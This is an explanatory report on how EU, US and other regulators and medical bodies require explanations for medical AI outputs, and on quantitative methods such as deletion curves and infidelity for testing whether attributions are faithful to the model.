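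EU lawmakers narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The term no longer covers AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger someone's health. An AI feature that suggests menu shortcuts on an MRI scanner, for example, would probably no longer be a safety component. The change does not affect a diagnostic program sold on its own, because the program is itself the product.

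### What must be interpretable, and to whom

Articles 13 and 14 both place duties on the provider, normally the manufacturer. Article 13 covers information and protects the deployer, meaning the hospital or practice that uses the system. Article 14 covers human oversight and protects both the deployer and the people who oversee the system in use, who will often be doctors. Neither article entitles a patient to an explanation.

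| Clause | What the provider must do | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| 13(1) | Make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately | "sufficiently"; "appropriate type and degree" |
| 13(2) | Supply complete, correct and clear instructions that deployers can understand | No test of whether they do understand |
| 13(3)(b)(ii) | State the accuracy that users can expect, and how the provider measured it | The provider chooses the metrics |
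| 13(3)(b)(iv) | Describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output | "where applicable" |
| 13(3)(b)(vii) | Give deployers information for interpreting the output | "where applicable" |
| 13(3)(d) | Describe the oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | Depends on which measures the provider chose |
| 14(4)(a) | Enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits and to spot malfunctions | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
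| 14(4)(b) | Enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine | The same |
| 14(4)(c) | Enable them to interpret the output correctly, considering the tools available | The same, and the tools are only an example |
| 14(4)(d) and (e) | Enable them to disregard, override or stop the system | The same |

Article 13(1) concerns interpreting a system's output, such as a sepsis risk of 0.60, not the millions of weights that produced it. How much it requires depends on what "interpret" means. Article 3 defines about 70 terms, but not "interpret", "explain" or "transparency". A manufacturer could argue that a doctor interprets 0.60 correctly by knowing that about 60 of every 100 patients with this score develop sepsis. Clear instructions and good validation would then be enough. Under a stricter reading, the doctor would also need to know which findings raised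 this patient's score.

The phrase "where applicable" in Article 13(3)(b)(iv) can also be read in two ways. It could mean that every provider must explain outputs wherever an explanation matters for safe use. But the clause only requires providers to describe whatever explanatory capabilities a system has, so the provider of a device without any would seem to have nothing to describe. On the second reading, a manufacturer that removes an unreliable heatmap has less paperwork than one that keeps it. It would still have to help deployers interpret the output, but could try to do so in other ways.

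Article 13(2) may be more useful to a sceptical notified body because it requires the instructions to be correct. If the manufacturer claims in them that the bright areas of a heatmap show what led the network to suspect pneumonia, a notified body could reasonably ask for evidence of fidelity before accepting the claim. The manufacturer could avoid the question by describing the heatmap more vaguely, but it would then be harder to argue that the heatmap helps doctors interpret the network's output.

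Article 14(4)(c) comes closest to mentioning attribution methods when it refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available". It requires that overseers be able to interpret the output "correctly", but it doesn't require the provider to include any particular tool. Correct interpretation is difficult to show if, for example, two closely correlated inputs can swap attribution scores when the manufacturer retrains the model.

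A manufacturer that adds a heatmap to satisfy point (c) could make it harder to satisfy point (b), the clause on automation bias, because a convincing heatmap may lead doctors to accept wrong outputs that they would otherwise have questioned. Inspecting the heatmaps cannot show whether they help doctors more than they mislead them. The manufacturer would have to observe doctors working with and without them.

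### A duty to test, without a pass mark

Articles 8 to 15, which set the requirements for high-risk systems, do not specify a metric or a pass mark for explanations. They do not specify either for accuracy, but they do require the provider to declare an accuracy figure and the metric used. No clause requires the provider to declare a figure for the fidelity or stability of an explanation.

Article 9(8) of the act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The better reading is that this can cover explanations, not just the model's predictions, because Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that a system complies with all the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. A provider that relies on a heatmap to comply with those two articles would then have to choose a metric and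 a threshold for the heatmap too.

The maker of the sepsis model might decide in advance to test it on 1,000 patients and require that, in at least 90% of them, changing the highest-scoring finding to normal lowers the predicted risk more than changing any other finding. The patient with both fast breathing and raised lactate would count as a success, because lactate has the higher score and a normal lactate level would lower the risk by 0.40, against 0.30 for normal breathing. Another manufacturer could set the threshold at 60%, or measure only whether doctors like the display. Both manufacturers would have fixed a metric beforehand, and the notified body would have no official figure to compare them with.

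Two other provisions could make the duty stricter over time. Article 8(1) ties compliance to the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a test that becomes routine among researchers may become hard for manufacturers to ignore. Article 15(2) requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". Those metrics could cover explanations, but the Commission is not obliged to include them. Academics have proposed ways to score attribution methods against the AI Act, but these have no legal force.

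### Who has a right to an explanation?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

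Annex I lists product laws, while Annex III lists uses of AI. The health-related uses in Annex III include triage of emergency patients, classifying emergency calls or dispatching ambulances, public authorities' decisions about eligibility for healthcare, and risk assessment for health insurance. A patient whom triage software places at the back of the queue could ask the hospital for an explanation under Article 86. A patient could not use Article 86 if scan-reading software missed their tumour, because ordinary diagnostic devices are high-risk only through Annex I.

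The emergency-call software that Amann and colleagues studied would probably fall within Annex III. If so, a caller who waited too long for an ambulance could ask for an explanation afterwards, even if the dispatcher had no use for one during the call.

Some Annex III systems can avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3), for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot use this exception, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's health. Most triage software would therefore remain high-risk. Article 86 does not require an attribution, so a hospital might explain that the software suggested a low priority based on the patient's age, pulse and symptoms, and that a nurse reviewed and confirmed it. The classification rules for Annex III start to apply on 2 December 2027, so the Article 86 right to an explanation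 is unlikely to have much practical effect before then.

### Data protection law and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The restrictions are tighter when such decisions use health data, as they then generally need the patient's explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest.

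Most medical AI advises a doctor who makes the final decision, so these rules will often not apply. But a doctor's formal approval may not be enough to avoid them. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital whose staff almost always follow a triage score.

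In Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court explained what "meaningful information" involves. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computing step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. It might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

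The words "actually applied" in effect require fidelity. An explanation that is easy to understand but misdescribes the model would fail to inform the person how their data was used. The Court's suggestion about changed data also fits a counterfactual explanation better than Shapley values. If the sepsis software raises an alarm above a risk of 0.50, the hospital could tell the patient that a normal lactate level would have given a risk of 0.20 and no alarm. The Shapley value for lactate is 0.30, from which the patient might wrongly conclude that the risk with a normal level would have been 0.30. However, the Court offered changed data as one possibility and did not prescribe a method or set an acceptable error rate.

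### When the AI Act's duties begin

The high-risk duties for medical devices were due to start on 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the start by a year. Its preamble attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
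| 27 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that limit duplicated duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices and other Annex I products |

Some devices will still be exempt after the last of these dates. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. In 2029, a hospital could therefore buy a new unit of an old model whose heatmaps nobody has checked against Article 13.

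MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, had wanted a single set of rules within the MDR and IVDR, not only a delay. Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) expresses disappointment that medical devices remain under the AI Act's high-risk requirements, although industrial AI received an exemption. Manufacturers must comply with both regimes, but they can combine the paperwork and include the AI requirements in their existing quality systems.

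The new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit duties under the AI Act where the device regulations provide equal or better protection. The Commission would do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council of the European Union. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection.

The Commission may limit Articles 13 and 14, among other provisions. The case for doing so is stronger for duties that the device regulations already impose, such as risk management, quality systems and detailed instructions for use. Those regulations also require software to perform reliably, but they contain no general requirement that a doctor be able to interpret an AI system's output. If the Commission treated ordinary instructions as equivalent to such a requirement, the AI Act would add little to what the MDR already demands.

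### The proposal to move medical devices out

A second reform could have a larger effect. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), or COM(2025) 1023, would revise the MDR and IVDR and change Annex I of the AI Act. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of that annex, which currently include both device regulations, but not to products covered by the laws in Section B.

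Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich (2026) explain in *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?* that, after the move to Section B, Articles 13 and 14 would no longer bind device makers directly. The Commission would have to write AI requirements into the device rules through implementing acts, taking the AI Act's high-risk chapter into account. Devices would need only the MDR or IVDR assessment.

"Taking into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom. It could copy Article 13 almost word for word or shorten it to a sentence about instructions. It could also require manufacturers of devices that display attributions to test those attributions, which the AI Act does not. The move might affect patients too, because only a short list of the act's provisions applies to Section B products, and Article 86, which provides the right to an explanation, is not on it. It is unclear whether patients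 would keep that right when triage software is also a medical device.

The proposal has advanced quickly since the summer. In June 2026, the Council of the European Union's progress report *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) recorded that several governments supported limiting how the AI Act applies to devices, and that some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector. Parliament was then aiming to vote in early 2027. Its public health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December.

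The Council adopted its own negotiating position on 8 December. On the same day, TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warned that fewer independent checks and weaker requirements for AI would create safety gaps. The association represents German testing companies, which have a commercial interest in independent checks, but the concern about AI requirements still deserves an answer. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a common text. Until that text enters into force, medical devices remain in Section A and the 2028 date stands.

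### The draft rule that names SHAP and LIME

Draft Annex 22 is the only EU text discussed here that names attribution methods, but it covers the manufacture of medicines and does not apply to diagnostic software. It would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, which drug factories must follow. It would apply, for example, to a camera system that rejects cracked or contaminated vials. The Commission opened it for consultation in July 2025, and it was still a draft on 4 November 2026.

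Clause 8.1 would require factories to record which features contributed to a model's decisions during testing. Where applicable, factories should highlight these features with techniques such as SHAP, LIME or heatmaps. Clause 8.2 would require a review of those features before the factory approves the test results, to check that the model relies on appropriate ones.

Staff would examine attributions across a whole set of images, as in the audit by DeGrave and colleagues, and would do so before the model goes into service. But the draft contains no test of SHAP, LIME or the heatmap. Suppose the camera system rejects vials because of a reflection that appears beside most cracks, while a coarse heatmap covers both. A reviewer who sees colour on the crack would approve the model. Under Clause 8.2, reviewers check plausibility, so they can detect a wrong feature only if the attribution method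 reveals it.

The draft is much stricter about the model's predictions. A factory must choose metrics such as sensitivity and specificity, set acceptance criteria before testing begins, and show that the model performs at least as well as the process it replaces. The same approach would work for attributions. The factory could add artificial reflections to images of defect-free vials, confirm that the reflections change the model's decisions, and count how often the heatmap highlights them. It would need to set the required success rate before looking at the results.

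### Standards and official guidance

EU product laws often state a goal and leave the technical detail to standards. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, which is one the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's *Official Journal*, is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. A standard could therefore supply the missing test without any change to the AI Act.

The most relevant candidate standard is prEN 18229-1, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The "pr" means it is a draft, so following it gives no presumption of compliance. It is meant for all high-risk AI, from software that ranks job applicants to software that reads radiographs. It is therefore unlikely to set a pass mark for heatmaps, because the acceptable error depends on the disease, the user and the decision. It could still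 require providers to state what an explanation is for and how they tested it.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 is a technical specification on explainability, published in 2025 by the two main international standards organisations. It describes methods of explanation and helps developers match them to the needs of different people. A manufacturer could use it to decide between a counterfactual and a heatmap. It does not set a minimum fidelity for the chosen method, and following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

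CEN and CENELEC have also looked at where health AI lacks standards. Committees can use this analysis to decide what to write next, but it contains no requirements for manufacturers to test their products against. The European Parliament and Council want the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. These would build on the general AI standards, so a detailed test for medical devices may have to wait until those are ready.

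For now, the main official guidance is MDCG 2025-6, which the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board issued in June 2025. It answers common questions about how the AI Act fits with the MDR and IVDR, including on transparency and human oversight. It is not binding, and its dates for devices are outdated because it predates the new timetable. It also sets no metric or threshold for explanations, so each notified body has to decide how much evidence to demand for a heatmap.

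## What do regulators and medical societies outside the EU ask for?

US law ties the regulation of clinical decision support software to explanation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, this software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient, can avoid regulation as a medical device if the professional can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. For AI that is still regulated as a device, the FDA's advice on explanations is more general and non-binding. The American Medical Association wants independent bodies to judge whether a product is explainable, and South Korea, China and the World Health Organization (WHO) also ask for explanations in some form. None of them has set a minimum score for how faithfully an attribution must reflect the model.

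### Which software escapes device regulation?

Software must meet all four conditions set by the Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets those conditions. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction.

To qualify, software must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or sensor, or a pattern of repeated measurements such as a heart tracing. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, a single blood pressure reading or a radiologist's written report. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

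A program that analyses a radiologist's report and suggests follow-up tests can therefore qualify for the exemption, but one that analyses the radiograph itself cannot, however well its maker explains it. The FDA also treats software as a device if it analyses electrocardiogram waveforms, gene sequences or readings from a continuous glucose monitor. The exemption does not cover imaging software, where heatmaps are most common. It is more relevant to attributions for patient-record data, such as SHAP scores.

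The FDA makes four recommendations for meeting the review condition. One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. The right-hand column below shows invented statements the maker of such software might provide.

| What the FDA recommends | What a doctor might read |
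|---|---|
| State the purpose, the intended user and the intended patients, and avoid time-critical tasks | "For family doctors planning long-term care for adults aged 40 to 75" |
| Identify the inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need | "Enter a seated blood pressure from the past six months" |
| Describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of validation | "A statistical model built on records from eight hospitals and tested at three others; few patients had kidney disease" |
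| Show relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected values | "No record of past smoking; the estimate may be too low" |

The FDA wants this plain-language background even when the software is complex or proprietary, so trade secrets do not excuse a developer from giving the doctor a basis to review. The FDA also advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader, and it notes that some may need to test whether doctors can use the information. These are recommendations, so a developer may take a different approach if it still lets the professional review the basis.

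The same heart software would be a device if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that a doctor facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review anything, and that people rely more on automated advice under time pressure. The sepsis model from the earlier examples would also be a device, even with a SHAP chart, because the FDA's list of devices includes software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm.

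According to the law firm Covington, the previous version of the guidance, from 2022, excluded urgent decisions under a different condition, the one about supporting judgement. The new placement makes more sense, because nobody can review an explanation they have no time to read. Covington also notes that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical". A warning that a patient may deteriorate within three days might or might not qualify.

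Covington describes a second change that puts more weight on explanations. In 2022 the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A doctor who is shown one drug instead of a list has no listed alternatives to compare it with, and only the stated reasons to go on.

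### What counts as reviewing the basis?

The FDA describes three products that would meet the review condition. The first lists treatments for kidney failure, names the practice guidelines it follows, describes how the patient's data match their criteria and reports any missing data. The second ranks cancer drugs by their results in published studies, gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The third suggests follow-up for people with chronic lung disease by comparing their daily walking distance with that of similar patients. In the first two cases, a doctor who doubts the recommendation can check it against the guideline or the study.

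A fourth product, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails. Its developer trained an algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and described its purpose, users and outputs clearly. But the doctor cannot tell which information the software took from the patient's record, or whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate. The doctor also has no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

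That last objection is the closest the FDA comes in this guidance to asking for attributions, but a bar chart of SHAP scores would not let a doctor verify the basis for a recommendation. Suppose the chart gives breast density and family history as the main reasons for recommending an ultrasound scan. The doctor can confirm that the patient has dense breasts and that this is a good medical reason for an ultrasound, but not that the model relied on it. The doctor has to trust the developer about that, whereas if the recommendation is based on a guideline, the doctor can review the actual basis.

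The FDA's guidance barely covers AI, and Covington describes it as silent on the subject. It mentions "AI/ML techniques" as one approach that a developer might summarise for users, but does not explain how a doctor could review the reasoning of a model with millions of weights. Two of its three successful examples are based on guidelines and published studies, which doctors already know how to read.

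Exempt software also goes on sale without review by the FDA, which might have checked the explanation. Developers can decide for themselves that their software qualifies. The FDA can object later, but a misleading chart gives it little reason to investigate. A developer with a persuasive but inaccurate chart could find it easier to claim the exemption than one who admits that the model is hard to explain.

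Excluding images and emergencies from the exemption reduces the risk to patients, but less than one might expect. The cancer drug software is exempt, and a bad ranking from it could cause a patient to miss months of effective treatment.

### What does the FDA ask of AI devices?

Imaging software, sepsis alarms and other AI devices normally need FDA authorisation, so the agency examines the evidence before they go on sale. Its expectations about explanations come mainly from two documents.

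The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's regulator published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning on 13 June 2024. They call it good practice to tell users how a device reaches its output when this information is "available and easily understood". They say this helps users assess the output critically. The condition excuses the makers of many neural networks, because the logic of those networks is not easily understood. The regulators also describe the principles as considerations, so a manufacturer that ignores them breaks no rule.

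The second document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is more detailed but is still a draft guidance. It covers what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage a device throughout its life. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. An earlier FDA list had put it in the second tier.

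The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the FDA's draft as an effort to ensure that people beyond the immediate users also understand a device's logic and how to interpret its outputs. The FDA itself would get far more detail than any doctor, including a description of the model full enough for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one.

In the draft, the FDA gives heatmaps as an example of a display that users can turn on or off. It recommends that manufacturers describe such features, say who can change the settings and consider how the features might affect users' decisions. The labelling should explain any visualisation that adds context to the output. In their risk assessment, manufacturers should also consider the harm that could result if users misunderstand the information they receive, including the logic behind an output.

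Guidance cannot create a binding duty to validate a heatmap, but this draft would give an FDA reviewer good grounds to ask for evidence. The agency defines validation as objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements for its intended use. If a manufacturer specifies that the heatmap marks the regions that most affected the output, the manufacturer should be able to show that it does. Federal law also prohibits false or misleading device labelling. As in Europe, a manufacturer can weaken the case for testing by describing the heatmap vaguely.

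The draft separates two kinds of validation, and both could miss a heatmap that misrepresents what the model relied on. Performance validation covers how well the model does its job, such as how many cancers it finds. Human factors validation and usability testing cover whether people can use the device safely and interpret its information correctly. Suppose a manufacturer shows heatmaps to 30 radiologists, and 29 correctly answer that the bright area is meant to show what contributed most to the score. The heatmap would pass this usability test even if the network had relied on a metal marker in a dark corner of the image, because the test only checks whether radiologists understand what the heatmap is meant to show.

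The FDA is much more specific about the model's predictions. It suggests reporting measures such as sensitivity, specificity and AUC, and asks for a confidence interval with every performance estimate. The labelling should describe the validation study's main endpoints, including the manufacturer's pre-set performance criteria, and how performance varies between groups of patients. A manufacturer could report a heatmap's fidelity in the same way, with a pre-set criterion, a confidence interval and separate results for each type of scanner. FDA scientists have proposed ways to evaluate explanations, but as research, not agency policy.

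The draft also covers shortcuts, such as a ruler that appears beside the melanomas in skin photographs. The FDA warns that such cues are particularly hard to detect if the validation data contain them too. Its main remedy is independent data, which means that test images should generally come from different sites than the training images. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate.

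Testing at new sites would have exposed the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found, but it would not expose a model's reliance on rulers if doctors at all three sites place them beside suspicious moles. A faithful attribution method could reveal that reliance.

Devices based on generative AI, which can produce explanations in fluent prose, may need separate rules. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices in August and asked for public comments. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the discussion paper is not guidance, not even draft guidance. The FDA's 26 questions fall under five headings, including risk assessment and monitoring after sale, but none of the headings is about explanation.

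### What do manufacturers and record systems disclose?

Most hospitals cannot see what a manufacturer submitted to the FDA. They depend on public summaries, which two audits from 2025 found often lack basic facts. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, in *npj Digital Medicine*, scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items. The average score was 3.3. Scores rose by only about 0.9 on average after the FDA and its partners published principles of good machine learning practice in 2021.

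*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, in *JAMA Health Forum*, covered 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023. The devices' summaries omitted the study design for 46.7% of them, the training sample size for 53.3%, and any demographic information about the patients for 95.5%.

These audits measured public disclosure, so the FDA may have seen much more than the summaries contain. But a hospital deciding whether a device suits its patients cannot use evidence that only the FDA has seen. The figures also suggest that voluntary principles have a limited effect. If manufacturers often leave out the size of the training sample, they are unlikely to volunteer the results of a fidelity test.

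A separate federal rule, known as HTI-1, covers predictive tools inside electronic health records. The federal health IT office issued it in January 2024, and the FDA's *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* links it to the same debate about transparency. The rule applies to developers of certified record systems, which most American hospitals use. From January 2025, these developers had to let users see 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supplied, including its purpose, inputs, training data and measures of validity and fairness.

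The list describes a model as a whole, not the reasons for an individual patient's score. Even so, a hospital knows not to use a sepsis model on the children's ward if the list shows that its training data included no children.

HTI-1 also filled part of the gap left by the Cures Act exemption, because it applied to predictive tools in certified records whether or not they were medical devices. But in December 2025, the health IT office proposed removing the list as part of a deregulation package called HTI-5. Hospitals should check whether the list is still in force before relying on it.

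### What does the American Medical Association want?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, has gone further than the FDA in asking for explanations. Its policies guide its lobbying and do not bind manufacturers. *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) describes the policy that AMA delegates adopted in June 2025. Under this policy, explainable AI with safety and efficacy data should be the norm in clinical use. Exceptions should be rare and justified, and they too need such data before regulators approve them or hospitals adopt them.

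The delegates also decided that explainability should not replace randomised trials or other evidence that a tool is safe and effective. This answers part of Alex John London's objection to relying on explanations. A manufacturer would have to provide both that evidence and an explanation, such as a heatmap, except in rare cases. The policy would still keep some accurate but opaque tools away from patients, which London would count as a harm.

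The AMA's reasons mostly concern the doctor's role. According to the AMA, the report behind the policy warned that an unexplained output takes the clinician's training and expertise out of the decision. Doctors may feel compelled to act on information without knowing its source or being able to judge its accuracy. The delegates also held that companies' concerns about intellectual property should not outweigh the need for explanations.

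The most useful part of the policy is that independent third parties, such as regulators or specialty societies, and not the developer, should judge whether a product is explainable. Under the Cures Act exemption, by contrast, the developer makes the first judgement and often the only one.

The AMA's definition requires an explanation to be "interpretable and actionable by a qualified human", but an inaccurate heatmap can easily be both. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over the left lung understands that it is supposed to show where the model found evidence, and can order a CT scan of that area. An independent specialty society that applied only this definition would approve the heatmap without learning whether the model used that part of the image. To find out, the society would need access to the model so that it could change the input and see how the output changes.

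Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA committed at its June 2026 meeting to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards and a framework for "evidence attribution, evaluation and validation" in decision support. "Evidence attribution" most likely means tracing a recommendation to the studies or guidelines that support it, since the AMA's other commitments from the meeting concern the quality of medical evidence and its sources. SHAP and Grad-CAM instead trace an output to parts of the patient's data.

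A chatbot might recommend a blood thinner and cite a relevant trial even though the text of the trial had no effect on its answer. Checking that the trial exists and supports the recommendation still helps the doctor judge the advice on its merits, but it does not show why the model gave that advice or whether it would give the same advice for a similar patient.

The AMA is stricter about software that health insurers use to refuse or reduce payment for care. It will press for laws that require insurers to give the doctor and the patient the specific clinical logic, the evidence and the version history of the tool behind a refusal. It also says these tools should undergo a full audit at least once a year, and another after any significant change to the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines. The same schedule would suit attributions in clinical tools, since retraining a model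 can change its explanations even when its accuracy stays the same.

### Other countries and the WHO

Britain relies mainly on the transparency principles that its medicines regulator, the MHRA, published with the FDA. Officials from both agencies also discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

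South Korea comes closer to a legal duty to explain individual outputs. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and classes AI in medical devices as "high-impact". Businesses that supply high-impact AI must plan and provide explanations of the final result, the main criteria behind it and the data used in training, as far as this is technically feasible. They could present the main criteria as a list of SHAP scores. But the act does not specify how accurately such a list must reflect the model, and a manufacturer could argue that a faithful explanation of a large neural network is not feasible.

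In its 2022 guideline for reviewing AI devices, China's device regulator expects makers of black-box algorithms to analyse which factors affect performance. It also suggests relating the algorithm to existing medical knowledge to make it more explainable. The performance analysis could expose a shortcut, for example by showing that accuracy falls when the images come from another brand of scanner. Relating the algorithm to medical knowledge can only show whether it is medically plausible.

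The WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health includes explainability among its six principles. The WHO asks that AI be as explainable as possible, with explanations suited to the person receiving them, so a patient and a radiologist might need different explanations of the same output. Governments can use the guidance when they write their own rules, but it includes no method for checking whether an explanation is true.

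## How can one test whether an attribution reflects the model?

Researchers can test an attribution's fidelity by altering the input and checking whether the effect on the output matches the attribution, by randomizing the model's weights and checking whether the heatmap changes, or by applying the attribution method to a model whose reasoning they already know. For other models, they have no correct heatmap to compare against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it.

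Comparing a heatmap with a radiologist's outline of a tumour cannot show whether the heatmap reflects the model. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a benchmark set of brain tumour scans in which earlier researchers could predict the tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. A classifier may rely on those parts, so a heatmap confined to the tumour could misrepresent the classifier.

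### Deletion and insertion curves

In a deletion test, software ranks the features or pixels by their attribution scores and removes them in steps, starting with the highest. After each step it records the model's output for the original diagnosis. If the ranking reflects the model, the output should fall quickly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, summarise the curve by the area under it. With $K$ equal steps, where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after step $k$ and $f$ is the model, the area is approximately

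$$\text{Area} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)})+f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

A deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first, so a low area under the curve of the model's output is good. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores those pixels first, so a high area is good.

Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of 0.90, and a tester removes the features a quarter at a time.

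| Share of features removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The area for the ranked order is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.05) ≈ 0.41. The two end values count half because each belongs to only one step.

The score of 0.41 is hard to interpret without the 0.59 from random removal, because removing features in any order eventually destroys the evidence, and some models lose confidence as soon as anything is missing. If random removal had also given 0.41, the attribution would have been no better than a guess. A single random order can score unusually high or low by chance, so the tester should average over many.

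Deletion and insertion can rank attribution methods differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that heatmaps that spread over a wide area score better on insertion, because they restore more secondary information early on, while sharper maps score better on deletion. The paper prefers deletion because the first steps stay close to the real image.

Lago and colleagues applied a one-step version to synthetic mammograms. They masked the region that each heatmap marked most strongly and ran the model again. The model's accuracy fell with Ablation CAM but stayed mostly the same with Eigen CAM, a method that summarises the main patterns in the feature maps. One of their examples is harder to accept, because they count a heatmap as having higher fidelity when it changed a lot after masking but the prediction stayed the same. On a deletion test, the unchanged prediction would be evidence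 against that heatmap.

### Correlation and infidelity

A deletion curve depends only on the order of the scores. A SHAP chart that gives lactate 0.30 and breathing 0.20 also makes a claim about amounts, and testers can check it by removing random groups of features. For each group $S$, they add up its scores $\phi_i$ and compare the total with the actual change in output:

$$r=\operatorname{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

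Here $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input without the features in $S$. A correlation of 1 means that groups with higher total scores caused proportionally larger changes. Doubling every score does not change the correlation, so this test cannot detect an attribution that exaggerates every effect equally.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that can. Infidelity is the average squared error of the attribution's predictions:

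$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^{2}\Bigr]$$

The tester subtracts a change $I$ from the input, and the attribution predicts that the output will fall by $I^{\top}\phi$. A perfect score is zero, which means the predicted fall matches the actual one. Here $\phi$ is an effect per unit of input. Shapley values are already total effects, so the tester adds up the scores of the removed features instead. Grad-CAM values have no natural units, and *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) gives a version of the formula that first rescales the map to fit the output changes as well as possible.

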